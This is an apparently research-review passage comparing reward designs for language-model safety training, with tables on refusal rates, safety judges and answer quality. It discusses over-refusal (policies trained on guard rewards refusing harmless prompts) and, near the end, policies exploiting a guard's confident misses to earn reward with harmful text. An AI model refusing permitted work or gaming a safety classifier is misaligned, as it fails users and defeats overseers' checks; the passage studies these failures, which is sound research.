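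The team judged safety with WildGuard and a much larger Qwen model, Qwen3-235B, to avoid grading the policy with the same guard model used to train it. All figures in this table are percentages. The last column is the win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of general answer quality, as judged by GPT-4.1.

| Policy | Safe (WildGuard) | Safe (Qwen3-235B) | Refusals | Arena-Hard wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
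| Non-thinking, before training | 64.7 | 47.5 | 12.9 | 9.5 |
| Non-thinking, guard only | 100.0 | 99.7 | 96.6 | 8.5 |
| Non-thinking, hybrid | 98.1 | 86.5 | 5.3 | 10.7 |
| Thinking, before training | 59.0 | 43.8 | 6.5 | 13.7 |
| Thinking, guard only | 100.0 | 99.7 | 95.2 | 11.7 |
| Thinking, hybrid | 97.4 | 83.4 | 6.2 | 16.6 |

With the guard's score as the only reward, the policy became almost perfectly safe by refusing almost every test prompt. Training with the hybrid reward made it refuse less often than before training and still made it far safer according to both judges.

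Most of the starting model's safe responses were not refusals. In non-thinking mode, WildGuard passed 64.7 per cent of its responses, and 12.9 per cent were refusals. If both figures cover the same prompts, at least half of its responses were safe without being refusals. Training with the guard-only reward replaced nearly all of these with refusals, as one would expect if the guard passed refusals more reliably.

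### Which prompts the refusal rate covers

The test set has 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 benign ones, and the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* defines the refusal rate only as the model's tendency to refuse user requests. If the model answered each prompt once, the reported rate of 5.3 per cent can't cover the benign prompts alone, because eleven refusals out of 210 would be 5.2 per cent and twelve would be 5.7.

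If the 96.6 per cent refusal rate in non-thinking mode covers all 2,210 prompts, the guard-only policy answered about 75 of them. Even if all 75 were benign, it refused about 64 per cent of the 210 benign prompts. The same calculation for thinking mode gives at least 49 per cent. If the rate covers only the 2,000 harmful prompts, 96.6 per cent is roughly what a developer would hope for, and it doesn't measure over-refusal. The Qwen team treats the high rate as a defect, which fits the first reading better but doesn't prove it.

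The policy didn't refuse everything in either case. It still won 8.5 per cent of Arena-Hard comparisons, against 9.5 before training, and its scores on mathematics, coding and science questions changed by less than a point in non-thinking mode. A model that refused these questions would have scored close to zero, so the refusals must have been concentrated on prompts like those in training. Ball and Haupt's smallest model, by contrast, also refused ordinary harmless questions.

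Under either reading, and in both modes, the hybrid policy refused at most 7 per cent of the *harmful* prompts. It had learned to respond to nearly all harmful requests without refusing, rather than to refuse them and answer harmless ones. This follows from the formula, which penalises refusals whether or not the prompt is harmful.

The safety ratings of those responses depended on the judge. In non-thinking mode, WildGuard rated 1.9 per cent of the hybrid policy's responses unsafe, while Qwen3-235B rated 13.5 per cent unsafe. For the guard-only policy, the figures were 0 and 0.3 per cent. Judges have more room to disagree about an answer that engages with a harmful request than about a refusal. By Qwen3-235B's ratings, the hybrid policy gave up a good part of the safety that the guard-only policy had gained. Qwen3-235B is not fully independent of the guard, because a version of the same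 model helped to label the guard's training data. It may miss some of the same unsafe responses as the guard, so the true unsafe rate could be higher than 13.5 per cent.

### How much of the gain came from the reward model

Unlike the guard-only reward, the hybrid reward includes the WorldPM score and penalises refusals. It may also be more lenient, because its formula penalises "unsafe" responses and the report doesn't specify whether "controversial" ones count as unsafe. A more lenient standard would explain some of the gap between 99.7 and 86.5.

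The refusal penalty doesn't need a reward model, because Qwen3Guard also labels whether a response is a refusal. A reward that combined the guard's safety verdict with this penalty would still come only from the guard, and it might have prevented most of the refusals. The Qwen team did not test that version. On harmful prompts, it could have rewarded blank or irrelevant replies, which are not unsafe and might not count as refusals. Adding the WorldPM score rewards the policy for writing something better.

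The Arena-Hard win rate is a clearer sign of the reward model's own effect. It rose above its starting level in both modes, from 9.5 to 10.7 and from 13.7 to 16.6. A penalty on refusals could raise it only if the starting model had refused a fair number of these ordinary questions, which is unlikely. Rewarding higher WorldPM scores is a better explanation, although the training prompts were all harmful. The gains are small, and a judge may prefer a style that reward models also favour.

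In thinking mode, the hybrid policy did worse than the guard-only one on science and mathematics. Accuracy on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, fell from 55.9 per cent to 53.1 with the guard alone and to 51.2 with the hybrid. Accuracy on the AIME 2025 mathematics problems rose from 65.6 per cent to 66.3 with the guard alone but fell to 63.5 with the hybrid. The hybrid policy did better on coding problems, scoring 27.7 per cent against 25.8 in non-thinking mode and 47.5 against 46.7 in thinking mode. The hybrid reward therefore helped with answers that a judge compares by preference, but had mixed effects on tasks with right and wrong answers.

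### Why this policy collapsed and larger ones did not

Ball and Haupt's three larger models kept their helpfulness under guard-only training, at least by GPT-4.1's scores. This table lists the five differences between their experiment and the Qwen team's that are most likely to matter.

| Possible cause | Qwen3-4B | Ball and Haupt's larger models | Tested with a guard-only reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
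| Prompts | All harmful | 38 per cent benign | No |
| Form of reward | 0/1, on reasoning and answer | Distance of *p* from 0.5, on the answer | Not for refusal collapse |
| Size of policy | 4 billion | 7 to 14 billion | Partly |
| Guard | Qwen3Guard, 4 billion | Llama Guard 2, 8 billion | Partly |
| Length of training | 20,400 filtered samples | One pass over 7,880 prompts | No |

The prompts are the most plausible cause. Kim and colleagues saw the same thing in a different setup. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on harmful prompts with only a safety reward, the reward quickly levelled off, responses became much shorter, and the model refused harmless and ambiguous prompts as well. In both cases, the training set contained no harmless prompts on which the model could have been penalized for refusing.

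That can't be the whole explanation, because Ball and Haupt's smallest model collapsed on the same mixture of prompts as the larger ones. When a guard scores them, harmless prompts may only dilute the harmful ones, so fewer updates push toward refusal. Testing this would require varying the share of harmless prompts while keeping the guard-only reward. Kim and colleagues varied the share, but they used a reward model to score the harmless prompts.

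The form of the reward could affect whether a model learns to refuse everything. The Qwen team's reward gives nothing for controversial content in either the answer or the reasoning before it, so a model can lose reward just by reasoning about a dangerous topic. The margin reward has no such rule, and it rewards clearly unsafe text as well as clearly safe text. Lee and colleagues compared a 0/1 reward with a probability, but they also rewarded answering harmless prompts, so their runs don't show which form is more likely to lead to blanket refusal.

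The effect of model size has been tested only roughly. Ball and Haupt trained models with 0.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters from one family on the same data, and only the smallest collapsed, in a single run. Qwen3-4B falls in the untested range between 0.5 and 7 billion. Size would explain the contrast if models below about 5 billion parameters tended to collapse, but refusing could also raise the smallest model's reward by more than it could raise the larger models' rewards.

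A weak guard probably did not cause Qwen3-4B's collapse. ShieldGemma and Granite Guardian did reduce the helpfulness of Ball and Haupt's 7-billion-parameter model, but the available evidence suggests that Qwen3Guard is a stronger classifier than Llama Guard 2. Its average F1 on the English response benchmarks in its technical report is 13 points higher than that of Llama Guard 3, which outperforms Llama Guard 2. An accurate guard can train a policy to refuse just as a poor one can, because it correctly classifies refusals as safe.

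Nobody has trained one of the larger models for longer under the margin reward to see whether it would eventually collapse too. It is therefore unclear whether Ball and Haupt's three models were safe from refusal collapse or would have reached it with more training.

### One scorer for harmful prompts, another for harmless ones

The simplest way to bring in a reward model is to use it only where the guard has nothing to add. Kim and colleagues did this after their harmful-only runs failed. Their method, TARS (Training Adaptive Reasoners for Safety), starts with light supervised training on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 and continues with GRPO on 2,000 prompts. On harmful prompts, the safety score comes from OpenAI's Moderation API, a classifier that returns a harmfulness score for each of several categories. With $m$ as the highest of these scores,

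$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the prompt is harmful and } m < 0.1 \\ 1 - m & \text{if the prompt is harmful and } m \ge 0.1 \\ \sigma(\text{GRM}(x, y)) & \text{if the prompt is harmless} \end{cases}$$

GRM is an open reward model trained on preferences, and σ maps its score to between zero and one. A response without correctly marked reasoning gets zero. Kim and colleagues introduced the flat region below 0.1 to discount small differences in the classifier's confidence as noise and leave the policy more room to explore. The flat region also keeps GRPO from amplifying tiny gaps between safe responses.

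Half of the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions, and the other half came from OR-Bench, whose prompts sound alarming but are safe to answer. Kim and colleagues trained five policies, with harmful prompts making up between 10 and 90 per cent of the training prompts. Policies trained on a larger share of harmful prompts resisted attacks better, but they also refused more often and reasoned at less length. Including the OR-Bench prompts reduced refusals without making the policy less safe.

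The paper recommends splitting the reward rather than using one reward model for every prompt, but its ablation only modestly supports this. When Kim and colleagues replaced the safety classifier with GRM, the policies lay close to the same trade-off curve between safety and refusal. Splitting the reward gave a wider range of trade-offs, including safer policies that refuse more often, but barely improved the trade-off at any given point. This is awkward for guard-only training, because TARS could almost do without the classifier. GRM could presumably rank a good refusal or a safe alternative above a useless one, which a harmfulness score can't do.

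TARS's success is also partly due to its long reasoning. Kim and colleagues trained other policies with the same rewards but no reasoning, and these had a worse balance of safety and refusal at every mixture of prompts. They measured harm with the HarmBench classifier under four kinds of attack, and refusals on XSTest, so other tests might rank the methods differently.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaAlign*, also treat harmful and harmless prompts differently, but use no guard model in training. Their safety reward checks the final answer for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and compares the result with the prompt's label:

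$$R_s = \begin{cases} r_f V_f + r_a V_r & \text{if the prompt is harmful} \\ r_f V_f - r_a V_r & \text{if the prompt is harmless} \end{cases}$$

Here $V_f$ is 1 if the response has the required format, $V_r$ is 1 if the answer is a refusal, and $r_f$ and $r_a$ are fixed weights. On harmless prompts, answers that aren't refusals can also earn a helpfulness bonus from FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, a preference-trained reward model. The method standardises this model's scores within each group and sets negative results to zero, so a below-average answer gets neither a bonus nor a penalty.

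Zhang and colleagues also trained a version without the reward model, AlphaAlign-Zero, on a 3-billion-parameter base model. Over-refusal fell steadily during training. This is good evidence that training can prevent refusal collapse without a preference-trained reward model. Some penalty for refusing harmless prompts is still necessary, but labelled prompts and a list of phrases were enough to provide it. However, this rule doesn't reward offering a safe alternative in response to a harmful prompt, and a list of phrases is easy to get around.

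The reward model improved the quality of answers. When Zhang and colleagues removed the helpfulness bonus from their full method, general ability suffered and safety did not improve. With the bonus, the three chat models they trained won 56.7, 60.0 and 57.9 per cent of AlpacaEval comparisons with their original versions. Lee and colleagues' Llama policies, trained with a refusal term but no reward model, lost most of their comparisons. The two studies used different models, prompts and algorithms, so the contrast is suggestive at best.

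*AlphaAlign* reports mixed results, although it claims to break the trade-off between safety and usefulness. On Qwen2.5-7B, training reduced the success rate of attacks from one benchmark from 27 to 0.3 per cent, but it also reduced the share of harmless prompts that the model handled correctly from 96.3 to 93.1 per cent. Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters handled more harmless prompts correctly after training but lost 8.3 points on school mathematics. The safety evaluation also began with the same refusal check used in training, so a response that opened with an apology and then gave harmful instructions might have counted as safe.

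Both methods, like Lee and colleagues' reward, depend on correct prompt labels. If a harmful request is mislabelled as harmless, *AlphaAlign* penalises the policy for refusing it.

### Adding a safety score to a helpfulness score

OpenAI researchers kept the reward model for all prompts and added a safety score to it. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, started from a reward model that human annotators' comparisons had taught only about helpfulness, with no unsafe requests in the data. That model couldn't tell a perfect refusal from a harmful answer. The total reward for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

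$$R_{\text{tot}}(x, y) = R_{\text{rm}}(x, y) + \sum_{i} w_i\, \phi_i(x, y)$$

Most of the features $\phi_i$ are probabilities that a simple statement about the response is true, such as "contains an apology", "is judgmental" or "contains disallowed content". A language model estimates each probability by answering yes or no, much as a guard does. The rules differ by type of request. When refusing criminal advice, the response should be short and free of judgment, while a reply to someone considering self-harm should be warm and encourage them to seek help. Refusing a harmless request counts as a failure.

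Ball and Haupt added a guard's margin to an unscaled reward model score, which may have drowned the guard out. Mu and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting the weights. They generated four responses of known quality to each training prompt and chose the $w_i$ to minimise

$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(x, y_b) - R_{\text{tot}}(x, y_a)\big)$$

averaged over all pairs in which $y_a$ should rank above $y_b$. The loss is zero once the better response leads by at least 1 in total reward, so the safety term becomes just large enough to overrule the reward model where necessary. With weights that Mu and colleagues set by hand, the policy was safer but refused more harmless requests. Fitting takes a few minutes on a laptop. The only human labels in the safety term were those on 518 responses, which the researchers used to tune the grader's instructions.

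Researchers on the team then graded the responses without knowing which model had written each one. F1 is the harmonic mean of the other two columns, and all figures are percentages.

| Reward | Not unsafe | Harmless requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness reward model only | 93.6 | 98.1 | 95.8 |
| Reward model with human safety comparisons | 100.0 | 84.7 | 91.7 |
| Helpfulness reward model plus rules | 97.3 | 97.0 | 97.1 |

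Training on human safety comparisons gave the safest policy, but it refused about 15 per cent of harmless requests. Adding rules to the helpfulness reward model reduced that to 3 per cent but made the policy somewhat less safe. The largest policy in these experiments was comparable in size to GPT-4, so this is one of the few relevant results on a model far above 14 billion parameters.

One ablation comes close to directly testing whether safety prompts need a reward model. On a medium-sized policy, Mu and colleagues dropped the reward model's score for all safety-related prompts and used the rules alone. The share of safe responses hardly changed, from 94.5 to 94.1 per cent. The share of harmless requests that the policy refused rose from 6.3 to 8.7 per cent, a difference well within the range of chance given the reported standard errors. (These figures assume that two column headings in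 the paper's appendix are swapped for these rows, as its text implies.) On safety prompts, the preference-trained score therefore added little to a set of rules that already penalised needless refusals. The ablation doesn't measure the quality of the answers, and the reward model still scored all other prompts.

Preference training can also cause refusal collapse. Mu and colleagues' first policy trained with human safety comparisons refused every harmless request in the evaluation set. They traced the failure to the annotators' data. Only a third of the harmless prompts came with an example of a bad refusal, so the data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. As a result, the reward model scored refusals of harmless requests nearly as high as helpful answers. Safety examples made up only 1 per cent of its training data. The researchers corrected the data by adding refusals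 as poor responses to harmless prompts. The results in the table come from the corrected version.

A reward model and a guard can therefore fail in the same way, by not scoring a good answer to a harmless question clearly above a refusal. A developer can fix the reward model by training it on better comparisons, but a guard that rates refusals as safe is working as intended.

Grader quality also affected over-refusal. Mu and colleagues tried graders of four sizes, whose average accuracy on the rules ranged from 44 to 94 per cent. Safety stayed about the same, but policies trained with the larger graders refused fewer harmless requests. The policy trained with the smallest grader seems to have learned mainly to refuse. A developer who relies on a small grader may therefore see good safety figures while the grader's errors lead the model to refuse harmless requests.

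### Multiplying the two scores

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the reward that OpenAI used in safety training for GPT-5. Earlier OpenAI models had learned to decide whether to comply or refuse from the intent they saw in the prompt, and small changes of wording could flip the decision. The model o3 gave full technical details when asked a neutrally phrased question about igniting pyrotechnics at a distance, and refused when a slightly more suspicious prompt asked for the same information. The new reward scores what the response contains:

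$$r = h \cdot s$$

The safety score $s$ is 1 for a response that complies with OpenAI's policy, 0 for a severe violation and in between for a borderline case. The helpfulness score $h$, also between 0 and 1, is high if the response does what the user asked or helps indirectly, for example by explaining a refusal clearly and offering a safe alternative.

Suppose a full answer to a dangerous request has $h = 0.9$ and $s = 0$, a bare refusal has $h = 0.1$ and $s = 1$, and a refusal with useful alternatives has $h = 0.6$ and $s = 1$. The rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so the refusal with alternatives scores highest, whereas a guard would score the two refusals alike. On a harmless question, a full answer with $h = 0.9$ and $s = 1$ gets 0.9, more than a refusal would. Unlike TARS and *AlphaAlign*, the formula doesn't need each prompt to be labeled as harmful or harmless.

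Multiplication, however, favors refusals over severe violations only if refusals get credit for indirect help. If $h$ were zero for every refusal, a refusal would earn no more than a severe violation. Even with that credit, a partial violation can earn more than a refusal. A response with $h = 0.9$ and $s = 0.5$ earns 0.45, more than the bare refusal or a refusal with a weak alternative at $h = 0.4$. The Qwen team's hybrid reward prevents this by placing unsafe responses at −10 or lower, below almost any refusal, and *Safe RLHF* guards against it less strictly with a limit on average cost. In Yuan and colleagues' scheme, the outcome depends on how steeply the safety score falls for minor violations.

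The experiment compared two models that differed only in safety training, with a setup like that of OpenAI's o4-mini. The test set held about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, with four responses per prompt. The model trained with the new reward was safer than the refusal-trained one on dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful applications, and about as safe on clearly benign and clearly malicious ones. It was also more helpful, and its remaining failures were less severe. These differences can't be attributed to the reward alone, because the supervised stage before reinforcement learning was also changed to teach the model to choose between a direct answer, a restricted answer and a refusal with alternatives.

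*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing line of training research that also moves from bare refusals toward explanations and safer alternatives. A guard's verdict is too coarse to reward this behavior, but the missing score need not come from preference comparisons. In their method section, Yuan and colleagues call both of their scorers reward models but do not describe how OpenAI trained them. They compared their method with refusal training, not with the same reward without the helpfulness score $h$. Removing $h$ would leave only the safety score $s$, which gives every policy-compliant refusal the maximum reward.

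## Keeping answers helpful without a preference-trained reward model

Safety training can make a model refuse harmless questions or answer them less well than before. A judge that detects refusals can penalise them, but it gives nearly the same score to all other responses, good or bad. Lee and colleagues tested whether this refusal score is enough, and whether asking the same judge a second question can replace a reward model.

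### What a refusal score leaves out

When Jev's refusal probability was the only reward on harmless prompts, Llama refused fewer of them. Refusals fell from 8.0 per cent to 6.0 and 7.2 per cent in the two seeds on XSTest, and from 28.7 per cent to 25.6 and 15.7 per cent on OR-Bench-Hard. But its answers got worse on AlpacaEval, where all 15 Llama checkpoints that Lee and colleagues trained with the probability reward, across both KL settings, lost to the starting model. The best checkpoint had a win rate of 0.423.

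On Qwen, the refusal score failed at both tasks. Refusals on OR-Bench-Hard rose from 17.9 per cent to 47.8 and 76.9 per cent, and the final win rates were 0.168 and 0.197.

The answers also became much shorter. On AlpacaEval, the starting Llama model averaged 444 tokens per answer, while the trained policies averaged 183 and 283. GRPO's rescaling may be partly responsible, because it amplifies tiny differences in refusal probability even when none of the eight responses is a refusal. The policy then learns to write whatever looks least like a refusal. Jev's question counts lecturing and deflecting as refusing, so dropping caveats and explanations could be an easy way to earn reward. Nobody has tested this explanation.

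Comparing conditions also suggests that the refusal score causes the loss of quality. On Llama, three other rewards for harmful prompts, with Jev's refusal score kept for harmless ones, still gave final win rates between 0.170 and 0.339. Replacing Jev with WildGuard for both kinds of prompt gave 0.403 and 0.452, so the loss depends on the classifier.

Training with WildGuard produced better answers but weaker safety in some respects. At step 100, both policies beat the starting model on AlpacaEval, but one had an attack success rate of 0.383, higher than before training. By step 300, the attack success rates had fallen to 0.040 and 0.063, and the AlpacaEval win rates had fallen too. The StrongREJECT harm score ended above its starting level in both seeds.

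### Adding a helpfulness grade

To reward better answers, Lee and colleagues asked Jev to rate how well a response fulfils the request, considering accuracy and completeness. The five levels run from 0, "not helpful at all", to 4, "extremely helpful". Jev returns a probability for each level, and their weighted average is the expected grade $\mathbb{E}[h]$. On harmless prompts, the reward is

$$r = \frac{\mathbb{E}[h]}{4} - p_{\text{ref}}$$

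Dividing the grade by 4 puts it between zero and one, the same range as the refusal probability. Harmful prompts keep the reward 1 − *p*.

Suppose Jev gives an answer probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.25 for levels 0 to 4. The expected grade is 2.7, and dividing by 4 gives 0.675. Subtracting a refusal probability of 0.03 gives a reward of 0.645. A thin answer with an expected grade of 1.5 and the same refusal probability gets 0.345. A refusal with an expected grade of 0.2 and a refusal probability of 0.98 gets −0.93. Under the refusal score alone, the good answer and the thin one would both get 0.97, so training would not favor the good one.

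This table gives the results at step 300, with seed 42 before seed 43. "Probability" is the condition without the helpfulness grade.

| Policy and reward | HarmBench attack success | OR-Bench-Hard refusals | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before training | 0.287 | 0.287 | 0.5 |
| Llama, probability | 0.040 / 0.153 | 0.256 / 0.157 | 0.227 / 0.341 |
| Llama, probability plus helpfulness | 0.017 / 0.033 | 0.428 / 0.229 | 0.594 / 0.532 |
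| Llama, WildGuard | 0.040 / 0.063 | 0.591 / 0.196 | 0.403 / 0.452 |
| Qwen, before training | 0.240 | 0.179 | 0.5 |
| Qwen, probability | 0.053 / 0.047 | 0.478 / 0.769 | 0.168 / 0.197 |
| Qwen, probability plus helpfulness | 0.027 / 0.117 | 0.702 / 0.266 | 0.441 / 0.465 |

With the helpfulness grade, Llama showed a modest gain in quality instead of a clear loss, and attack success was lower than without the grade in both seeds. Five of the six Llama checkpoints beat the starting model, but all six Qwen checkpoints lost to it. In Qwen's second seed, attack success was more than twice as high with the grade as without it.

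The grade may have worked about equally well on the two models. It raised the final win rate by an average of 0.28 on Llama and 0.27 on Qwen. Qwen's win rate stayed below 0.5 because Qwen had lost more quality than Llama under the probability reward.

Longer answers don't explain the gain over the starting models. With the helpfulness grade, Llama averaged 316 and 307 tokens per answer, down from 444 before training. The judge might have other biases, though, and Lee and colleagues did not compare its verdicts with human judgments. If the judge and Jev favour the same style, the win rate overstates the improvement.

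### Over-refusal remains

The helpfulness grade penalises a refusal twice, through a low grade and a high refusal probability, yet three of the four policies trained with it refused more OR-Bench-Hard prompts than their starting models did. Refusal rates differed by 44 percentage points between the two Qwen runs and by 20 points between the two Llama runs. The runs in each pair differed only in random seed, so two seeds per model are too few to show whether the grade raises or lowers over-refusal.

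The main results include ten pairs of runs that differ only in seed. In eight pairs, the run with the lower attack success rate on HarmBench also refused more OR-Bench-Hard prompts. In the other two, the attack success rates were less than two percentage points apart. The lowest attack success rates are therefore probably partly due to a general tendency to refuse, which training on borderline prompts did not remove.

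Tests on everyday questions don't reveal this tendency to refuse harmless requests. The Llama policy with the best final AlpacaEval win rate, 0.594, also refused 43 per cent of OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. A developer who checked only AlpacaEval would conclude that the policy had become more helpful and miss that it had become less helpful to users who ask such questions.

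### Preference data by another route

These runs trained no reward model, but preference data still influenced the reward. Lee and colleagues chose between two candidate helpfulness questions by testing them on 300 pairs of responses from UltraFeedback, a dataset whose preference labels come from AI feedback. With the question they chose, the preferred response received a higher grade in 77.0 per cent of the pairs.

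Choosing between two questions adds at most one bit of information to the reward. Most of what the grade captures about good answers must come from Jev's training, which may have included preference comparisons. The experiment therefore shows that a developer can skip the costly step of fitting a reward model, but not that a helpfulness score can do without preference data.

It also can't show that the substitute is as good as a reward model, because no run used one. Evidence from other studies is only loosely comparable. Zhang and colleagues, who added a bonus from a preference-trained reward model, reported AlpacaEval win rates of 56.7 to 60.0 per cent. The Llama runs with Jev's grade came close to that range and the Qwen runs did not, but the two studies used different training prompts and policies. The Qwen team's hybrid reward raised answer quality with a preference-trained score, but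 the team didn't try a prompted grade in its place. A direct test would train the same policy once with Jev's grade and once with a reward model's score, keeping everything else fixed.

### Direct scoring in 2023

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) made a similar comparison outside safety in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, which studied reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), where a language model does the labelling instead of people. The lead author is a Google researcher, not the Lee of *Jev-as-a-Reward*. In the usual version, the language model compares pairs of responses and a reward model learns from its choices. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, identifies two key questions: how well the AI's preferences match human judgment, and how its bias affects what the policy learns.

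On a harmless dialogue task, human raters judged 88 per cent of responses harmless when the reward model was trained on AI comparisons, compared with 76 per cent when it was trained on human comparisons and 64 per cent before reinforcement learning. Correcting for response length widened the gap slightly. The researchers estimated that AI labelling was more than ten times cheaper, but the policy with the highest harmlessness rate was still trained against a reward model. Raters judged only harmlessness on this task, so a policy could have scored higher by refusing more often.

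The same team also removed the reward model, in a method called direct RLAIF. The language model rates each response from 1 to 10, and the score is the average rating weighted by the model's probabilities:

$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\, P(i \mid y, x)$$

The method then rescales the score to lie between −1 and 1. Jev's helpfulness grade is the same calculation with five levels.

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* makes a comparison that *Jev-as-a-Reward* does not. On summarisation, it compares using a small language model's scores directly as the reward with using a reward model trained on the same language model's labels. Human raters preferred the summaries from direct scoring 60 per cent of the time, or 56 per cent after correction for length. The researchers suggest that the reward model becomes less accurate during training because it learned from the starting policy's text, and the policy's writing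 gradually changes. Direct scoring avoids this problem because the scoring model was not trained on that text.

The small model was also bad at comparing pairs. When the researchers swapped the order of two summaries, it still chose the one in the same position 56 per cent of the time. Its choices matched human preferences in only 62.7 per cent of cases, compared with 78.0 per cent for the largest model. Direct scoring avoids position bias because it scores one response at a time. The reward model may therefore have performed worse than direct scoring because its labels were poor, and one trained on better comparisons might have performed better than direct scoring.

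On helpful dialogue, raters preferred the policy trained directly on a language model's scores to its starting model 66 per cent of the time. A policy trained on human comparisons was preferred to the same starting model 64 per cent of the time, but raters did not compare the two trained policies with each other. The starting model also did the scoring, so direct scoring improved answers without a stronger model as judge.

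Two training details may have helped preserve quality. The KL coefficient was 0.05, fifty times the value in the main Jev runs, and the algorithm did not divide rewards by each group's standard deviation. The researchers did not try direct scoring on harmless dialogue, so their results support using it to reward good answers but not safety.

### Written guidelines for a general model

AI feedback has since moved beyond pairwise labels. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a newer approach in which language models grade responses against written rubrics on tasks without a checkable answer. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to the safety training of reasoning models, with GPT-4o, a general language model, as the judge. No guard model contributes to the reward, and Llama Guard is used only in the evaluation.

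On harmful prompts, the reward adds four scores with equal weight:

$$R = R_{\text{reasoning}} + R_{\text{harmless}} + R_{\text{consistent}} + R_{\text{useful}}$$

The first score measures whether the reasoning identifies the danger in the request, the second whether there is harmful content, and the third whether the final answer follows from the reasoning. The usefulness score rewards constructive advice alongside a refusal. Another language model writes guidelines for each prompt in advance, such as a list of helpful safe advice, and GPT-4o grades responses against them. In a check on separate responses, GPT-4o and human annotators agreed on 93 per cent of the helpfulness grades.

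Sun and colleagues removed each of the other three scores in turn but not the usefulness score, so its contribution is unknown. Their results do show that rewarding useful advice on harmful prompts doesn't stop a model from refusing harmless ones. This table gives average percentages for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Safe responses to harmful prompts |
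|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.7 | 51.7 |
| *SAVeR²* without benign prompts | 47.7 | 99.0 |
| *SAVeR²* with benign prompts | 22.3 | 96.1 |

The benign prompts come from FalseReject, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Responses to them are scored separately, for recognising that the request is safe and for answering it well. Adding these prompts more than halved the refusals but lowered safety by about three points. The model still refused nearly five times as many harmless prompts as before training, although *SAVeR²* describes its over-refusal as minimal.

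The rubric's wording may be part of the problem. The published grading prompt for these requests gives 0.2 points for each of five criteria, which include separating the safe parts of the request from the risky ones and explaining the risks, but don't include correctness. A direct answer to a wholly harmless question could lose points for leaving out a warning.

To protect reasoning ability, Sun and colleagues train on mathematics, code and general knowledge at the same time, with rewards from checking the answers. They also adjust the safety update $u$ wherever it conflicts with the update $v$ that would improve reasoning, which it does when the inner product $u \cdot v$ is negative. The corrected update is

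$$u' = u - \frac{u \cdot v}{v \cdot v}\, v$$

The correction removes the part of the safety update that opposes reasoning, and leaves the update unchanged if the inner product is zero or positive. For sufficiently small steps, the corrected update can't make the model worse on the reasoning tasks in the batch. This guarantee doesn't cover everyday advice or writing, because those tasks contribute nothing to $v$.

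After training, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 64.8 per cent across tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge, down from 65.5. Its accuracy fell more on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, from 39.8 to 33.7 per cent, a loss of about ten of 166 problems. A version trained with GRPO on a single safety verdict averaged 61.8 per cent across the same tests. The method also ran on the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, which is far larger than the other models trained in this line of research. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 86.6 to 85.3 per cent.

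Training hardly changed the 7-billion-parameter model's scores on two sets of professional tasks, which went from 49.8 to 49.6 on GDPval and from 16.0 to 15.7 on ProfBench. On MoReBench, which tests moral reasoning, the trained model scored 57.6 for helpfulness, against 56.5 and 43.7 for two other safety-trained models. The starting model has no MoReBench score, so this comparison doesn't show whether training made the model more helpful.

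*SAVeR²* is therefore good evidence that a prompted grader can supply a safety reward while leaving most measured abilities intact. It doesn't include a pairwise comparison of everyday answers like AlpacaEval, where the Jev runs without a helpfulness grade did badly. It also doesn't test replacing GPT-4o's usefulness score with a preference-trained reward model.

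## How policies exploit a safety classifier's errors

A guard-only reward is high for every response the guard passes, including harmful ones it passes by mistake. If training makes those responses more common, the reward rises and the guard can't detect the harm. How much a policy can exploit these mistakes depends partly on the errors the guard makes before training starts.

### Errors before training

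Some of a safety classifier's apparent errors are disagreements about what counts as harmful. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* finds that WildGuard fits the labels of the Aegis prompt benchmark but flags far too much on OpenAI's. No single setting of Qwen3Guard suits both benchmarks. When the 4-billion-parameter version counts "controversial" prompts as safe instead of unsafe, its F1 rises from 68.3 to 80.7 per cent on OpenAI's benchmark but falls from 90.8 to 76.3 per cent on Aegis.

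There is less disagreement about responses, which are what a guard scores when it supplies the reward. The same switch changes Qwen3Guard's F1 by at most about five points on the English response benchmarks. But guards can still differ widely on a topic that one developer cares about and another ignores. On the Qwen team's own test of Chinese responses about politically sensitive subjects, Qwen3Guard reaches an F1 of 90.3 per cent and WildGuard 17.7 per cent. A policy trained against either guard would learn that guard's rules, whether or not they match the developer's.

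Other errors are plain misses. Lee and colleagues tested three safety judges on 1,609 WildGuardTest responses that people had labelled harmful or harmless. For each judge, they excluded the 19.4 per cent of responses it was least confident about and counted the errors among the rest.

| Judge | Harmful responses confidently passed (of 267) | Share | Harmless responses confidently flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
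| Jev | 30 | 11.2% | 0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 29 | 10.9% | 4 |
| WildGuard | 33 | 12.4% | 1 |

A confident miss is a harmful response that a judge passes with high confidence, which for Jev means a *p* below 0.07. Nearly all of Jev's confident errors are confident misses, so a policy trained to lower *p* can score well by producing harmful text.

The three judges also miss many of the same responses. Of Jev's 30 confident misses, Llama Guard 3 confidently passes 15 and WildGuard 16. If the errors were independent, Llama Guard 3 would share about three of these misses. A newer version of Jev had 29 confident misses on the same test and still no confident false alarms, so the update did not fix the problem.

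### A well-calibrated judge can still miss harm

A judge is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts verdicts into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

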